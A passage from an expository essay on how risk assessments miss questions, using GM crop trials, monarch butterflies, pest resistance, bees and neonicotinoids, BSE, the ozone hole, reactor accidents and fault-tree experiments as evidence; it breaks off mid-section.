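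In January 2004, the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), which advised the British government on GM releases, concluded that GM beet and spring rape would have adverse effects, as defined in the 2001 directive, if farmers managed them as in the trials, and that GM maize would not (reproduced in SeedQuest's *Farm-scale evaluation results*, 2004). ACRE was now treating the loss of weeds as an environmental harm, a large change from the 1990s, when British regulators had treated weeds in GM rape as a problem for farmers.

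ACRE also said it would expect similar results from conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crops. The trials tested a way of controlling weeds and provided almost no evidence about the inserted gene. Smaller plot experiments had already found that the gene had little or no ecological effect. This is a good reason to assess all herbicide-tolerant crops in the same way, but regulators would never have paid for the trials if the crops had not been GM.

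Researchers in the BRIGHT trials reached an apparently different answer. They found that GM beet and winter rape, grown in rotation with ordinary cereals, did not deplete the soil of weed seeds, according to GMWatch's *New report says field management key for GM* (2004), a news report on a campaign site. The two findings may be compatible, because both depend on how farmers manage the fields, and Firbank and colleagues found that the effect of beet had largely disappeared by the second year.

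### Genes that escaped from oilseed rape

The disputed question in the 1990s was whether the tolerance gene would pass into field mustard and stay there. In Quebec, Suzanne Warwick and colleagues found a population in which it did. Their 2008 paper, *Do escaped transgenes persist in nature?*, reports 85 hybrids among about 200 plants in 2002 but only five among 200 in 2005. By then one plant carried the tolerance gene and had the normal number of chromosomes for field mustard, and it passed the gene to about half of its tested offspring. The gene had persisted for six years with little or no spraying to favour it.

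Both sides had therefore been partly right. Most hybrids did badly, as the official advice had assumed, but a minority of them was enough for the gene to persist. One population cannot show how often this happens, and the researchers did not find that the plants caused any harm.

Squire writes that feral rape can last more than ten years on waysides and disturbed ground, and that his institute found some cross-pollination even between fields several kilometres apart. He expects little effect on other wild plants, but GM volunteers can be a problem for farmers because they end up in the harvest. If a crop has 100 plants per square metre and one of them is a GM volunteer, the harvest is 1 per cent GM, twice the 0.5 per cent limit the EU was considering for plants used in experiments. In 2003, after thousands of simulations, the trial scientists advised against sowing rape in the former trial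 fields, because two years had not been long enough to be sure of staying below the limit.

A parliamentary committee wanted future trials to last at least four years. ACRE's *Response to the report of the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee* (2004) rejected the idea, arguing that releases of GM crops are not irreversible because officials can withdraw the seed from sale. This looks like the kind of background assumption the trials should have made people suspicious of. Withdrawing seed stops new sowing but does not remove plants already growing on verges, so the argument is much stronger for maize, which leaves no feral populations in Britain.

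### The monarch butterfly and the wrong crop

The best-known question about GM crops and insects concerned the monarch, a North American butterfly whose caterpillars eat only milkweed. In 1999 John Losey and colleagues fed monarch caterpillars milkweed leaves dusted with Bt maize pollen. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* reports that after four days, about half as many caterpillars were alive as in the control group. In their original assessment, US regulators had mainly considered endangered butterflies, and monarchs were common at the time.

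Bt maize is designed to kill caterpillars, so it was not surprising that its pollen could kill monarch caterpillars. The risk to monarchs depended on how many would eat a harmful dose. To be harmed, a caterpillar has to be on a milkweed in or near a Bt maize field during the week or two when the maize sheds pollen, and the leaf has to carry a harmful amount. Suppose that half of all monarch caterpillars live in or near maize, a third of that maize is Bt, a fifth of the caterpillars are there at the right time, and 1 in 100 of those eats a harmful dose. Then the pollen would harm about 1 caterpillar in 3,000.

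Those numbers are invented, but researchers collected real ones in a joint effort by regulators and industry. In 2001 Mark Sears and colleagues combined them and concluded that pollen from the main commercial types of Bt maize had a negligible effect on monarch populations. The exception was event 176, the type Ciba-Geigy had applied to sell in Europe. Its pollen was much more toxic, and companies were already taking it off the American market.

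EFSA's *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report* still describes the risk from the remaining maize to European butterflies and moths as hypothetical. Only extremely susceptible species would be in danger, and nobody has identified one, which EFSA says is mainly because there are few data on non-pest species. Its experts recommended keeping the maize 20 metres away from protected habitats.

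Meanwhile, farmers were removing the milkweed. *Eastern North American Monarch Butterfly Conservation Needs and Opportunities* (Oberhauser, 2026) reports that most milkweed in the Upper Midwest in the 1980s and 1990s grew in maize and soybean fields, because older methods of weed control did not kill it. In 1996 herbicide-tolerant varieties made up 7 per cent of US soybeans and none of the maize. By 2014 they made up over 90 per cent of both, and milkweed had largely disappeared from the fields. *Interpreting surveys to estimate the size of the monarch butterfly population* reports that the area monarchs cover in their Mexican wintering forests fell by more than 80 per cent between 1999 and 2016.

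Karen Oberhauser has argued for this explanation for over a decade, and she now says it has widespread scientific support. There is decent evidence, though, that milkweed loss is not the only cause. Several long-term summer counts of monarchs in the Midwest found no decline, so some researchers think that more monarchs are dying on the way to Mexico. Oberhauser replies that people in Mexico would then be finding a shrinking share of the butterflies that volunteers tag, and they are not. But she also reports that the groups of monarchs roosting together during the autumn migration have shrunk more in the south than in the north, which does suggest deaths on the way.

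The decline of monarchs west of the Rocky Mountains is another problem for the milkweed explanation. Their numbers also crashed after 1997, a year after a fall of 67 per cent in the east, even though cropland covers far less of the West, according to *Monarch Butterflies in Western North America*. Farmers had barely begun to plant the new crops by then, and a common cause, perhaps weather, may have contributed to both falls. The later eastern decline fits milkweed loss better. The algorithm in *The Dynamic Shift Detector* searched the winter counts from 1995 to 2017 for a lasting change. The best fit was a single break after 2003, although later breaks fitted nearly as well.

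Milkweed loss in farm fields is therefore well established, and it probably caused a substantial part of the eastern decline. The size of that part is still disputed, but the suspected effect is far larger than any estimate for the pollen. The public argument was about a toxin in one GM crop, although the herbicide used on another was the greater danger to the butterfly. Relevant evidence was already available in 2001, when a pollen paper led by Oberhauser reported that caterpillars were at least as dense on milkweeds in farm fields as on milkweeds elsewhere. About ten years passed before she and John Pleasants published the case that losing those milkweeds had caused the decline.

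### Resistance in insects and weeds

Pest resistance was the most accurate of the early worries. Entomologists call it *practical resistance* when insects in the field have evolved enough resistance to make a Bt crop less effective. *Dominance and fitness costs of insect resistance* requires that more than half the individuals in a population are resistant and that there are problems controlling the pest in the field. There were three such cases in 2005 and 26 by 2020, according to *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops*. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* reports that the 26 cases involve 11 pest species in seven countries and nine Bt toxins.

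The count comes from a 2023 study by Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues of 73 combinations of pest, toxin and country. They found no loss of susceptibility in 30 of these, so resistance is common but not inevitable. The European corn borer, the target of the maize disputed in the 1990s, remained susceptible for more than twenty years before researchers reported a resistant population in Canada in 2019. This is consistent with refuges having worked for that pest, but does not prove that they did.

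The fallback plan of replacing a failed Bt gene with another has become less viable. Resistance has left only two, one or no effective toxins against some major maize pests, according to *Seven Years of Monitoring Susceptibility to Cry1Ab and Cry1F*. However, this count does not measure Austria's main worry, that organic growers would lose their Bt sprays. Diamondback moths had already evolved resistance to those sprays before anyone sold a Bt crop.

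Weeds became resistant too, mostly because the same herbicide killed their competitors year after year, rather than through the gene transfer that European regulators had argued about. Gilbert (2013) explains in a Nature feature that farmers used to combine several herbicides with ploughing, and that tolerant crops allowed them to rely on glyphosate instead. The International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database now lists more than 50 species with glyphosate-resistant populations.

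That number overstates the role of GM crops, since some of these weeds evolved in orchards and other places without GM crops. Gilbert also points out that 64 weed species resist atrazine, although no company has made a GM crop that tolerates it. Heavy reliance on any single herbicide seems to be enough to produce resistant weeds.

### Lacewings, other insects and the official reviews

Field studies were fairly reassuring about the lacewings that had died in the Swiss laboratory. In 2007, Michelle Marvier and colleagues combined 42 field experiments on Bt maize and Bt cotton. Insects and other invertebrates that the crops were not meant to kill were more common in Bt fields than in conventional fields treated with insecticide, but some groups were less common than in unsprayed conventional fields. The average effect therefore depended on what the Bt fields were compared with, as it had in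 the arguments of the 1990s.

In 2022 Michael Meissle, Steven Naranjo and Jörg Romeis published a systematic review of field studies that covered only Bt maize, and found few differences between it and unsprayed maize. The clearest decline was in a wasp whose young live inside corn borers. This is a real ecological effect, but any method that removed the corn borers would presumably cause it. Romeis had taken a side in the lacewing dispute, but pooling published field data gives researchers' preferences less room to affect the result than designing a feeding experiment does.

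The broadest review is still *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), for which a US National Academies committee examined more than 900 publications. The committee found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were riskier to human health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, though it added that long-term environmental change is hard to assess. It also judged that researchers had not shown glyphosate to be the cause of the monarch decline, but had not agreed to rule it out.

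The committee called evolved resistance a major problem but classed it as agricultural, as British regulators had done with tolerant weeds. Someone who counts lost weed control as an environmental harm, because farmers respond by spraying more, could accept all of the committee's evidence and still reject its main conclusion.

### A count of hits is not a probability

| Question | What researchers found | Strength of the evidence |
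|---|---|---|
| **Do herbicide-tolerant crops change wildlife in the field?** | fewer weed seeds after rape, more after maize, a short-lived loss after beet | strong for weeds, moderate for insects, indirect for birds |
| **Can a tolerance gene persist in a wild relative?** | yes, in a few plants | good, but from one population; no harm shown |
| **Do GM rape plants persist after the crop?** | yes, for years, mainly at a cost to farmers | fairly strong |
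| **Does Bt pollen harm monarch populations?** | very little, apart from one discontinued maize | fairly strong for monarchs, thin for rare European species |
| **Did the loss of milkweed reduce monarch numbers?** | probably | strong for the loss of milkweed, disputed for the size of the effect |
| **Do pests evolve resistance to Bt crops?** | yes, in 26 cases by 2020 | strong |
| **Do weeds evolve resistance to glyphosate?** | yes, in more than 50 species | strong, though GM crops are only part of the cause |
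| **Does Bt maize reduce lacewings and other predators?** | little or no effect compared with unsprayed maize | fairly strong |

Researchers found some effect for six of the eight questions, and a substantial harm for perhaps four. This doesn't mean that the next question added about a new technology has a 50 or 75 per cent chance of uncovering a real problem.

People studied these questions because they already had reason to suspect an effect, and governments paid for large trials only where the dispute was fierce. A committee that added a hundred routine questions would probably find far fewer effects. The count also depends on how the subject is divided. Splitting Bt resistance by pest species would turn one hit into 11, while adding a separate row for each predator that Bt maize left unharmed would add dozens of misses. The count also excludes harms that nobody has looked for.

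The six hits are not independent either. Most of them come from two processes: farmers change how they spray when a crop allows it, and pests and weeds evolve when people keep killing them in the same way. The effective sample size is therefore closer to two than to eight. Both processes were well known in farming before anyone made a GM crop.

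## Case histories of institutional habits that delay a new question

Other fields have had delays like those over GM crops in the 1990s, so the peculiar politics of European farming may not fully explain them. In each case, a routine made some question look unnecessary. In the GM case, two British ministries funded research separately and left the movement of rape plants between fields and verges unstudied. An *institutional habit* like this can delay a question without anyone deciding against asking it.

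Measuring the delay requires knowing when the first serious warning came, when officials accepted it, and when they changed what assessors have to ask. The date of the first warning is often debatable.

### Bees and the single dose

In 1994 French farmers began sowing sunflower seeds coated with imidacloprid, which Bayer sold as Gaucho. Imidacloprid is a neonicotinoid, one of a family of insecticides that plants absorb and carry into all their tissues, including the pollen and nectar. Beekeepers soon reported that bees were not returning from the sunflower fields and that honey harvests had collapsed.

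The standard test measured *acute toxicity*. Laboratory staff gave bees a single dose, counted the dead over the next two days or so, and calculated the dose that kills half of them. Assessors then divided the amount of insecticide applied per hectare by this lethal dose and treated a result below 50 as low risk. This method makes sense for a spray that hits a bee once, but with a coated seed, the amount per hectare is a poor guide to what a bee swallows. It was also easy to assume that bees would hardly encounter an insecticide buried in the soil.

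A single dose of about 4 nanograms of imidacloprid per bee kills half of a group of honeybees. Suppose nectar contains 2 nanograms per gram and a bee drinks a tenth of a gram a day. It swallows 0.2 nanograms a day, a twentieth of the lethal dose, so the acute test raises no concern. But after 20 days the bee has swallowed 4 nanograms. Whether that kills it depends on how quickly it breaks the chemical down, which a single-dose test doesn't measure. Counting dead bees also misses *sublethal* effects, such as a bee losing its ability to find its way home.

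In 2001 Séverine Suchail and two French colleagues reported that bees fed small amounts of the insecticide imidacloprid for days died after total doses at least 60 times lower than the acute lethal dose. Later studies did not support such a large difference. James Cresswell pooled the feeding studies in 2011 and concluded that realistic doses would not kill honeybees but would reduce their performance by 6 to 20 per cent.

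France suspended the use of Gaucho on sunflowers in 1999, but EU-wide restrictions took much longer. In 2012 Mickaël Henry and colleagues fitted bees with radio tags and found that a sublethal dose of another neonicotinoid made them more likely to get lost. In new guidance published in 2013, EFSA asked for tests of repeated doses and of effects on larvae. The guidance also covered bumblebees and solitary bees, and exposure through dust, water and later crops grown in soil containing residues. The Commission restricted three neonicotinoids the same year and banned their outdoor use in 2018.

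National governments never fully endorsed the 2013 guidance, however. Manufacturers objected that few products would pass its first stage. They also argued that a field trial would have to be impractically large to detect a 7 per cent loss of colony size, the limit EFSA had chosen. EFSA published a revision in 2023, after farm ministers had settled on a limit of 10 per cent.

Standard protocols let regulators in one country accept results from another, because laboratories everywhere use the same method. But they also delay work on new questions, since somebody must first standardise a way of answering them. The OECD, for example, did not adopt a ten-day feeding test for honeybees until 2017.

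The choice of honeybees as the test animal hid other effects. Most bee species nest in the ground, but honeybees do not. Susan Willis Chan and Nigel Raine reported in 2021 that squash bees nesting in soil treated with imidacloprid produced 89 per cent fewer offspring than bees in untreated soil. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, the last chapter of a 2013 report on missed warnings, says that some harms appear only in the colony and cannot be predicted by testing single bees.

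The new questions turned out to matter, but the evidence of harm is stronger for wild bees and bumblebees than for the honeybees that beekeepers had complained about. In a Swedish field experiment published in 2015, Maj Rundlöf and colleagues found fewer wild bees and slower-growing bumblebee colonies in fields of neonicotinoid-treated oilseed rape, but no clear effect on honeybee colonies.

### BSE and the sheep that harmed nobody

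Sheep in Britain have had scrapie, a fatal brain disease, for more than two centuries, and nobody has ever shown that a person caught it. In November 1986 government vets recognised a similar disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. It spread through feed made from animal remains, and officials thought cattle had caught scrapie from sheep in the feed. If so, two hundred years of people eating mutton was good evidence that beef was safe.

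A working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in February 1989 that the risk to people from BSE (mad cow disease) was remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. The Phillips Inquiry, an official investigation led by a senior judge, found in October 2000 that officials had gone on quoting the reassuring conclusion for years as though it were scientific certainty.

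Researchers already knew from laboratory experiments that passing scrapie through a new species could change which animals it infected next. So even if BSE had started as scrapie, scrapie's record in sheep was an unreliable guide to what the disease would do after passing through cattle. In May 1990 vets found a similar disease in a pet cat, although no cat was known to have caught scrapie. That same month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his small daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras to reassure the public about beef.

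On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten young people with a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, had most likely caught it through exposure to BSE. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain. The inquiry concluded that BSE probably did not come from scrapie, although other scientists still think it might have.

A related assumption made the epidemic in cattle worse. In 1988 the government banned cattle and sheep remains from cattle feed, but it paid little attention to traces left in feed mills. Officials assumed that an animal had to eat a lot of infected material to catch the disease. An experiment later showed that one gram was enough. Tens of thousands of cattle born after the ban developed BSE.

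Scrapie was the best comparison anyone had for BSE in 1988, and the government did ban cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food in 1989, even though it thought the risk was remote. The inquiry accepted that ministers and officials believed what they told the public. It was highly critical of how slaughterhouses applied the ban, and people probably don't take much care over a rule when they have heard it is only a precaution.

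The question of whether humans could be infected was therefore on the list almost from the start. The analogy made that question look answered, so it delayed follow-up work more than it delayed anyone asking the question.

### What NASA's software did to the ozone readings

When a NASA satellite recorded the Antarctic ozone hole, a computer program marked readings below 180 Dobson units, the usual unit for measuring ozone, as probable errors. It did so because nobody had ever seen so little ozone. The program kept the marked readings, although a popular story says it threw them away for years.

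NASA scientists later explained that in July 1984, while processing measurements from the previous October, they noticed a cluster of flagged ozone readings over Antarctica. They compared these with figures from a ground station at the South Pole, which had mistakenly reported a normal value of about 300 Dobson units. Before the NASA team published, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in Nature in May 1985 that October ozone over their own station had fallen from about 300 units to about 200.

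The British group had hesitated too. Its instrument was old, so the group replaced it and checked the low values for several seasons. Farman also thought that if the fall was real, the Americans would surely have seen it from space.

The error threshold probably caused a delay of about a year at most, and checking a strange reading against an independent instrument is sound practice, so the ozone hole is a weak example of a habit causing a long delay. A more important assumption was in the atmospheric models, which included reactions between gases but left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that chlorine from refrigerants and spray cans would destroy ozone, but modellers expected a slow loss of a few per cent, mostly high in the stratosphere. A loss of a third over Antarctica therefore looked like an instrument fault.

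Scientists corrected this quickly. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, and research flights in 1987 produced strong evidence for them. In September 1987, before those results were available, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals. The response was so fast partly because the 1974 warning had already put ozone loss on the agenda.

### Reactor accidents that nobody had a number for

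In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team listed faults that could start an accident, estimated at each stage how likely the next safety system was to work, and multiplied the probabilities. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, that sequence happens once in 100,000 years. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences, the team estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

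A sequence of events that nobody lists adds nothing to the estimated total risk. Hansen and Tickner note in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the same 2013 report, that the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette has argued that assessors typically underestimate risks partly because they treat unidentified ones as zero. Assessors often treat causes that are hard to quantify the same way.

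Rasmussen's team estimated how often operators would skip a step or leave a valve in the wrong position, but largely left out operators who misunderstand what is happening and choose the wrong action as a result. Hansen and Tickner, drawing on Shrader-Frechette, overstate the omission when they write that the study's estimates left out human error.

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. A gauge reading led the operators to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with a similar stuck valve in September 1977, but their reactor was running at low power and they found the problem in time. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that built both reactors, then urged the company to send out clearer instructions,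 but these had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island before the accident.

Regulators could also have made better use of the study, whose results implied that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that safety rules focused on. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's risk estimate was too high or too low, but that the stated margin of error was far too narrow.

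The study covered *external events*, such as earthquakes and floods, only briefly. The NRC did not ask all American plants to examine them systematically until 1991. Japanese regulators' plans for severe accidents covered only causes inside the plant, according to a 2012 parliamentary inquiry.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami about 14 metres high disabled most of its backup generators. The plant was prepared for waves of about 6 metres. A government panel had warned in 2002 that a large tsunami could originate anywhere along that stretch of coast, and in 2008 engineers working for TEPCO, the plant's owner, calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres.

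Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, but analysts had usually calculated the risk for one reactor at a time. If two reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown per year and the causes are independent, the chance that both melt down in the same year is 1 in 100 million. But if a tenth of each reactor's risk comes from floods that would disable both, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times higher. Analysts had done this kind of calculation for the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire in the early 1980s, so the method was available long before the accident.

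By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,000 years in total. Rasmussen's rate implies an average of 0.7 core melts in that time, with about a 3 per cent chance of three or more. There were at least three (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima). This suggests that the rate was too low, but it is not a fair test of the study, which was based on two American plants and did not claim to cover Soviet reactors.

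Leaving a cause out of a risk assessment has the same effect on the total as setting its risk to zero. Analysts have a reasonable excuse for omitting a cause they cannot quantify, since an invented number looks more precise than it is, but for earthquakes in Japan almost any number would have been better than zero.

### A remark in the toxicity committee

On 28 March 2006, a British government advisory committee on toxicity was discussing evidence that a group of compounds might cause cancer in people. One member said, "We have a particular responsibility to seek to avoid false positives". Nobody objected or suggested that missing a real cancer risk would be at least as bad as a false positive. Wynne (2025) recounts this in *How Has Science come to be Recognised and Institutionalised*, quoting a 2008 study by Erik Millstone and colleagues.

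Wynne attributes this to a norm the committee had borrowed from research, where a false discovery misleads everyone who builds on it, while a missed one usually does little harm because somebody else can find it later. But when a committee that protects public health misses a risk, people go on being exposed to it. As the argument about inductive risk implies, how to weigh the two errors is a value judgement, and Wynne points out that nobody had openly made it as a policy decision.

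The norm is also built into routine statistics. Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent chance of a false positive but plan for a 20 per cent chance of a false negative, and many studies miss real effects more often than planned. Suppose a chemical doubles the share of rats that get tumours, from 10 to 20 per cent, and researchers compare 50 treated rats with 50 untreated ones. With the 5 per cent threshold, they would miss the effect about seven times out of ten. The unequal scrutiny of the lacewing studies also made it more likely that a real effect would be missed.

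The remark is weak evidence. It is a single sentence reported by critics of official risk assessment, and the other members may have stayed silent for unrelated reasons. Nobody has shown that it changed the committee's advice, so it can't be linked to a specific delay. It mainly illustrates a broader finding from *Risk-assessment policies*, in which Millstone and colleagues examined five countries and the international body that sets food standards. They found that regulators always had policies about such choices, whether stated or implicit. WHO's *Paper by Millstone et al. (2008)* (2009) notes discrepancies between the study and the actual practice of an international committee on food additives.

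The dates for the other cases are as follows.

| Question | First serious warning | Official acceptance | Change in what assessors ask or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do small repeated doses harm bees?** | 1994, French beekeepers | 1999 in France, 2013 in the EU | EFSA guidance of 2013, revised in 2023 |
| **Can people catch BSE?** | 1989, Southwood's caveat; 1990, the cat | March 1996 | much stricter controls on beef and feed from 1996 |
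| **Can ozone collapse over Antarctica?** | early 1980s, ground readings | 1985–86 | cloud reactions in models from 1986 |
| **Can operators misread a small leak?** | September 1977, Davis-Besse | October 1979, presidential commission | new training and instructions after 1979 |
| **Can a tsunami disable several reactors?** | 2002, Japanese government panel | 2011 | new Japanese safety rules in 2013 |

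The delays range from about two years to nearly two decades. They were shortest where one dramatic measurement or accident settled the matter, and longest for bees, where the harm was gradual and had several possible causes.

### The "Late lessons" reports

The European Environment Agency has compiled the largest collection of such histories. For *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the agency asked experts to date the early warnings about each hazard and describe what people did with them. The editors drew 12 lessons from 14 case studies, which included BSE and the ozone layer. The agency's *Introduction* (2013) to the second volume reprints them. According to these lessons, governments should acknowledge ignorance, look for blind spots in scientific knowledge, take account of real-world conditions, use the knowledge of lay people, and remove institutional obstacles to learning.

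These lessons fit the cases above well, but the first volume is not independent support for the theory. Two of its editors, Wynne and Stirling, had developed the distinction between ignorance and uncertainty years earlier, so its use in the lessons is unsurprising.

The second volume lists causes of delay that have little to do with ignorance, including short political and financial horizons, cautious standards of proof in environmental and health science, and powerful vested interests. It also describes "harm expansion", as when researchers linked asbestos to lung scarring between 1906 and 1929, to lung cancer in 1955, and to mesothelioma, another cancer, by 1960. The European Environment Agency reports similar sequences for smoking, lead, radiation and PCBs (a group of industrial chemicals), often with harm found at lower and lower doses.

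Discoveries of additional harms are decent evidence that risk assessments widen their questions, but mainly for substances already known to be dangerous. Once researchers know that asbestos scars the lungs, they have good reason to look for other diseases. A chemical that passes its first tests gets less attention, so any harms those tests missed will take longer to find.

### Habit and deliberate suppression

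Many of the delays in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) occurred because companies with money at stake worked to keep the answer in doubt after someone had raised the question. The report says that beryllium producers hired public relations firms to dispute evidence that the legal exposure limit failed to protect workers. Experts warned about lead in petrol in 1925, but for decades almost all the research came from industry or scientists it paid. These delays can be explained without any hidden assumption.

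Habit and suppression can occur in the same case. At Minamata in Japan, the chemical company Chisso released methylmercury into a bay where people caught fish. The company knew about the discharge and hindered research into the disease that followed. Doctors, who had nothing to gain from the mistake, also failed at first to recognise that the mercury was harming unborn children, because the medical consensus was that it could not cross the placenta. One way to distinguish habit from suppression is to ask whether people with no stake in the product, or with a stake in finding the harm, also overlooked it.

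By this test, the ozone case is clearly habit. BSE is mostly habit, although the agriculture ministry did restrict information about the disease in the first half of 1987. At Fukushima, leaving tsunamis out of accident planning may have been a habit in the 1990s, but by 2008 TEPCO had already asked the question. It had its own estimate of 15.7 metres and chose to commission more study instead of building defences.

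Hansen and Tickner summarise David Ozonoff and Leslie Boden's reasons why health agencies prefer not to respond to a hazard. If an agency acknowledges a hazard, the public expects it to act and may ask why it did not act sooner, while the affected industry may accuse it of causing hysteria. Officials in that position can avoid responding without hiding anything if they find the existing test reassuring and do not look much further.

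### What case histories leave out

The main objection to all this evidence is again that historians picked the cases because harm followed. Reasoning by analogy often works. Regulators usually do well when they approve each year's updated flu vaccines based largely on experience with earlier ones, which is the same kind of reasoning as the argument from scrapie.

These case histories cannot show that a habit is dangerous, because they do not record how often people relied on it safely. Suppose that officials carry out 1,000 assessments and rely on a familiar analogy in 900 of them. They miss a serious harm in 9 of those 900 and in 1 of the remaining 100, so the failure rate is 1 per cent with or without an analogy. A historian who studies only the ten failures will find an analogy in nine of them and could wrongly blame the analogy.

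The agency's choice of cases adds to the problem. According to its *Introduction*, the editors selected topics for the second volume with an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee, and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health. They looked for authors who had already studied their cases extensively. Such authors know their subjects well, but people who have spent years warning about a hazard are unlikely to conclude that the warning came at about the right time.

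Even a biased selection of cases can show how a habit causes a delay, because the acute test could not have detected slow poisoning no matter how well acute tests work in general.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Anyone who wants longer question lists also has to consider the opposite error, the false alarm. The agency's editors wanted to include false alarms in the first volume and invited industry to suggest some, but received no suitable examples. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) then used a literature search and expert interviews to collect 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. Many of them came from a few books by critics of regulation.

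They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. They looked first at reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and finally at individual studies. The totals below come from the list of cases in the 2013 chapter.

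| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Real risk** | 28 | acid rain |
| **Evidence still unsettled** | 32 | mobile phones |
| **Alarm without regulation** | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
| **Critics considered only part of the risk** | 7 | nuclear power |
| **Reducing one risk would increase another** | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| **False positive** | 4 | saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American products containing it had to carry a warning. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism was specific to rats. In this case, the background assumption that rats resemble people led to a false alarm rather than a missed harm. In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and Hansen and Tickner report that the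 programme caused some deaths. The other two cases were restrictions on irradiated food and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against precaution. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) agreed that counting false positives was an excellent idea but objected to how they did it. He argued that they labelled very uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria would make false positives hard to find even if there were many.

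The list partly supports Cox. It classes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, as a real risk, although the US food regulator regards it as generally safe. It classes the effect of Bt maize on the monarch butterfly as unsettled, more than a decade after researchers found that the pollen's effect was negligible. But the list also seems to understate some risks. It classes BSE and its human form as unsettled, although the human form had killed well over a hundred people. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

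The 32 unsettled risks matter more than any single entry. If half of them turned out not to exist, false positives could rise from 4 to as many as 20, against 44 real risks, and would no longer be a negligible share.

The review also does not establish the 2013 chapter's claim that false positives are rarer than false negatives. The 88 cases are complaints about regulation, and the agency's other cases are missed warnings. Neither set is a sample of all decisions, so comparing their sizes does not show which error is more common. A better study would take every chemical that one agency assessed in a given year, including those that caused no controversy, and check the decisions twenty years later.

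The review also counts only regulations, so it leaves out decisions to study a suspected risk further, which are the usual result of adding an item to an assessment. Further study is normally much cheaper than a ban, so even a high rate of false positives among regulations would not be a strong argument against asking more questions. But raising a question can do harm even when no regulation follows. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested, based on a study of 12 children, that the MMR vaccine might be linked to autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine and large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell.

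## Experiments on whether people notice missing possibilities

Since the 1970s, psychologists and risk researchers have tested whether people notice what is missing from a list of possibilities. Most participants were students, but some were car mechanics or specialists in oilseed rape.

### The car that would not start

The best-known experiments used a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Engineers draw fault trees to estimate how often complicated systems fail, and Rasmussen's team used them for its reactor study. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew one for a car that fails to start. Six branches each named a type of problem, such as a weak battery or a faulty ignition, with specific causes listed underneath. The seventh branch was "all other problems".

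Participants estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch. One group saw the whole tree, while another saw it without three of the named branches. Removing branches from the diagram does not prevent those failures, so the second group should have moved them into "all other problems". The students' average answers were as follows, in per cent.

| Branch | Full tree | Shortened tree | Shortened tree, if nobody overlooked anything |
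|---|---|---|---|
| **Battery** | 26.4 | 43.2 | 26.4 |
| **Starting system** | 19.5 | (removed) | (removed) |
| **Fuel system** | 19.3 | 30.9 | 19.3 |
| **Ignition** | 14.4 | (removed) | (removed) |
| **Other engine problems** | 7.6 | 11.6 | 7.6 |
| **Vandalism and mischief** | 5.1 | (removed) | (removed) |
| **All other problems** | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |

The correct figure for the last row is 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8. The last row should have risen sixfold, but it only roughly doubled.

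Even the doubling is weak evidence that the students noticed the missing branches. The four branches that remained account for 61.1 per cent of failures in the full tree. If the students had noticed nothing and simply scaled these up to total 100 per cent, "all other problems" would have come to 7.8 / 61.1, or 12.8 per cent, and the battery to 43.2 per cent. Their average answers were 14.0 and 43.2 per cent, so on average they made almost no allowance for missing causes such as the ignition.

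Experienced mechanics did better, but those who saw a shortened tree still gave only about 22 per cent to "all other problems", half of the 44 per cent they should have given. Mechanics repair ignition systems for a living, so they must have known about the missing causes.

Fischhoff and colleagues also asked some participants to think about how complete the tree was, but this helped only partly. When the researchers split one branch into two, people gave the two a higher combined probability than others had given the single branch. Adding detail to the tree made little difference.

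### Four explanations

The original explanation was that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (*availability*), and that a branch shown on the page comes to mind more easily than a missing one.

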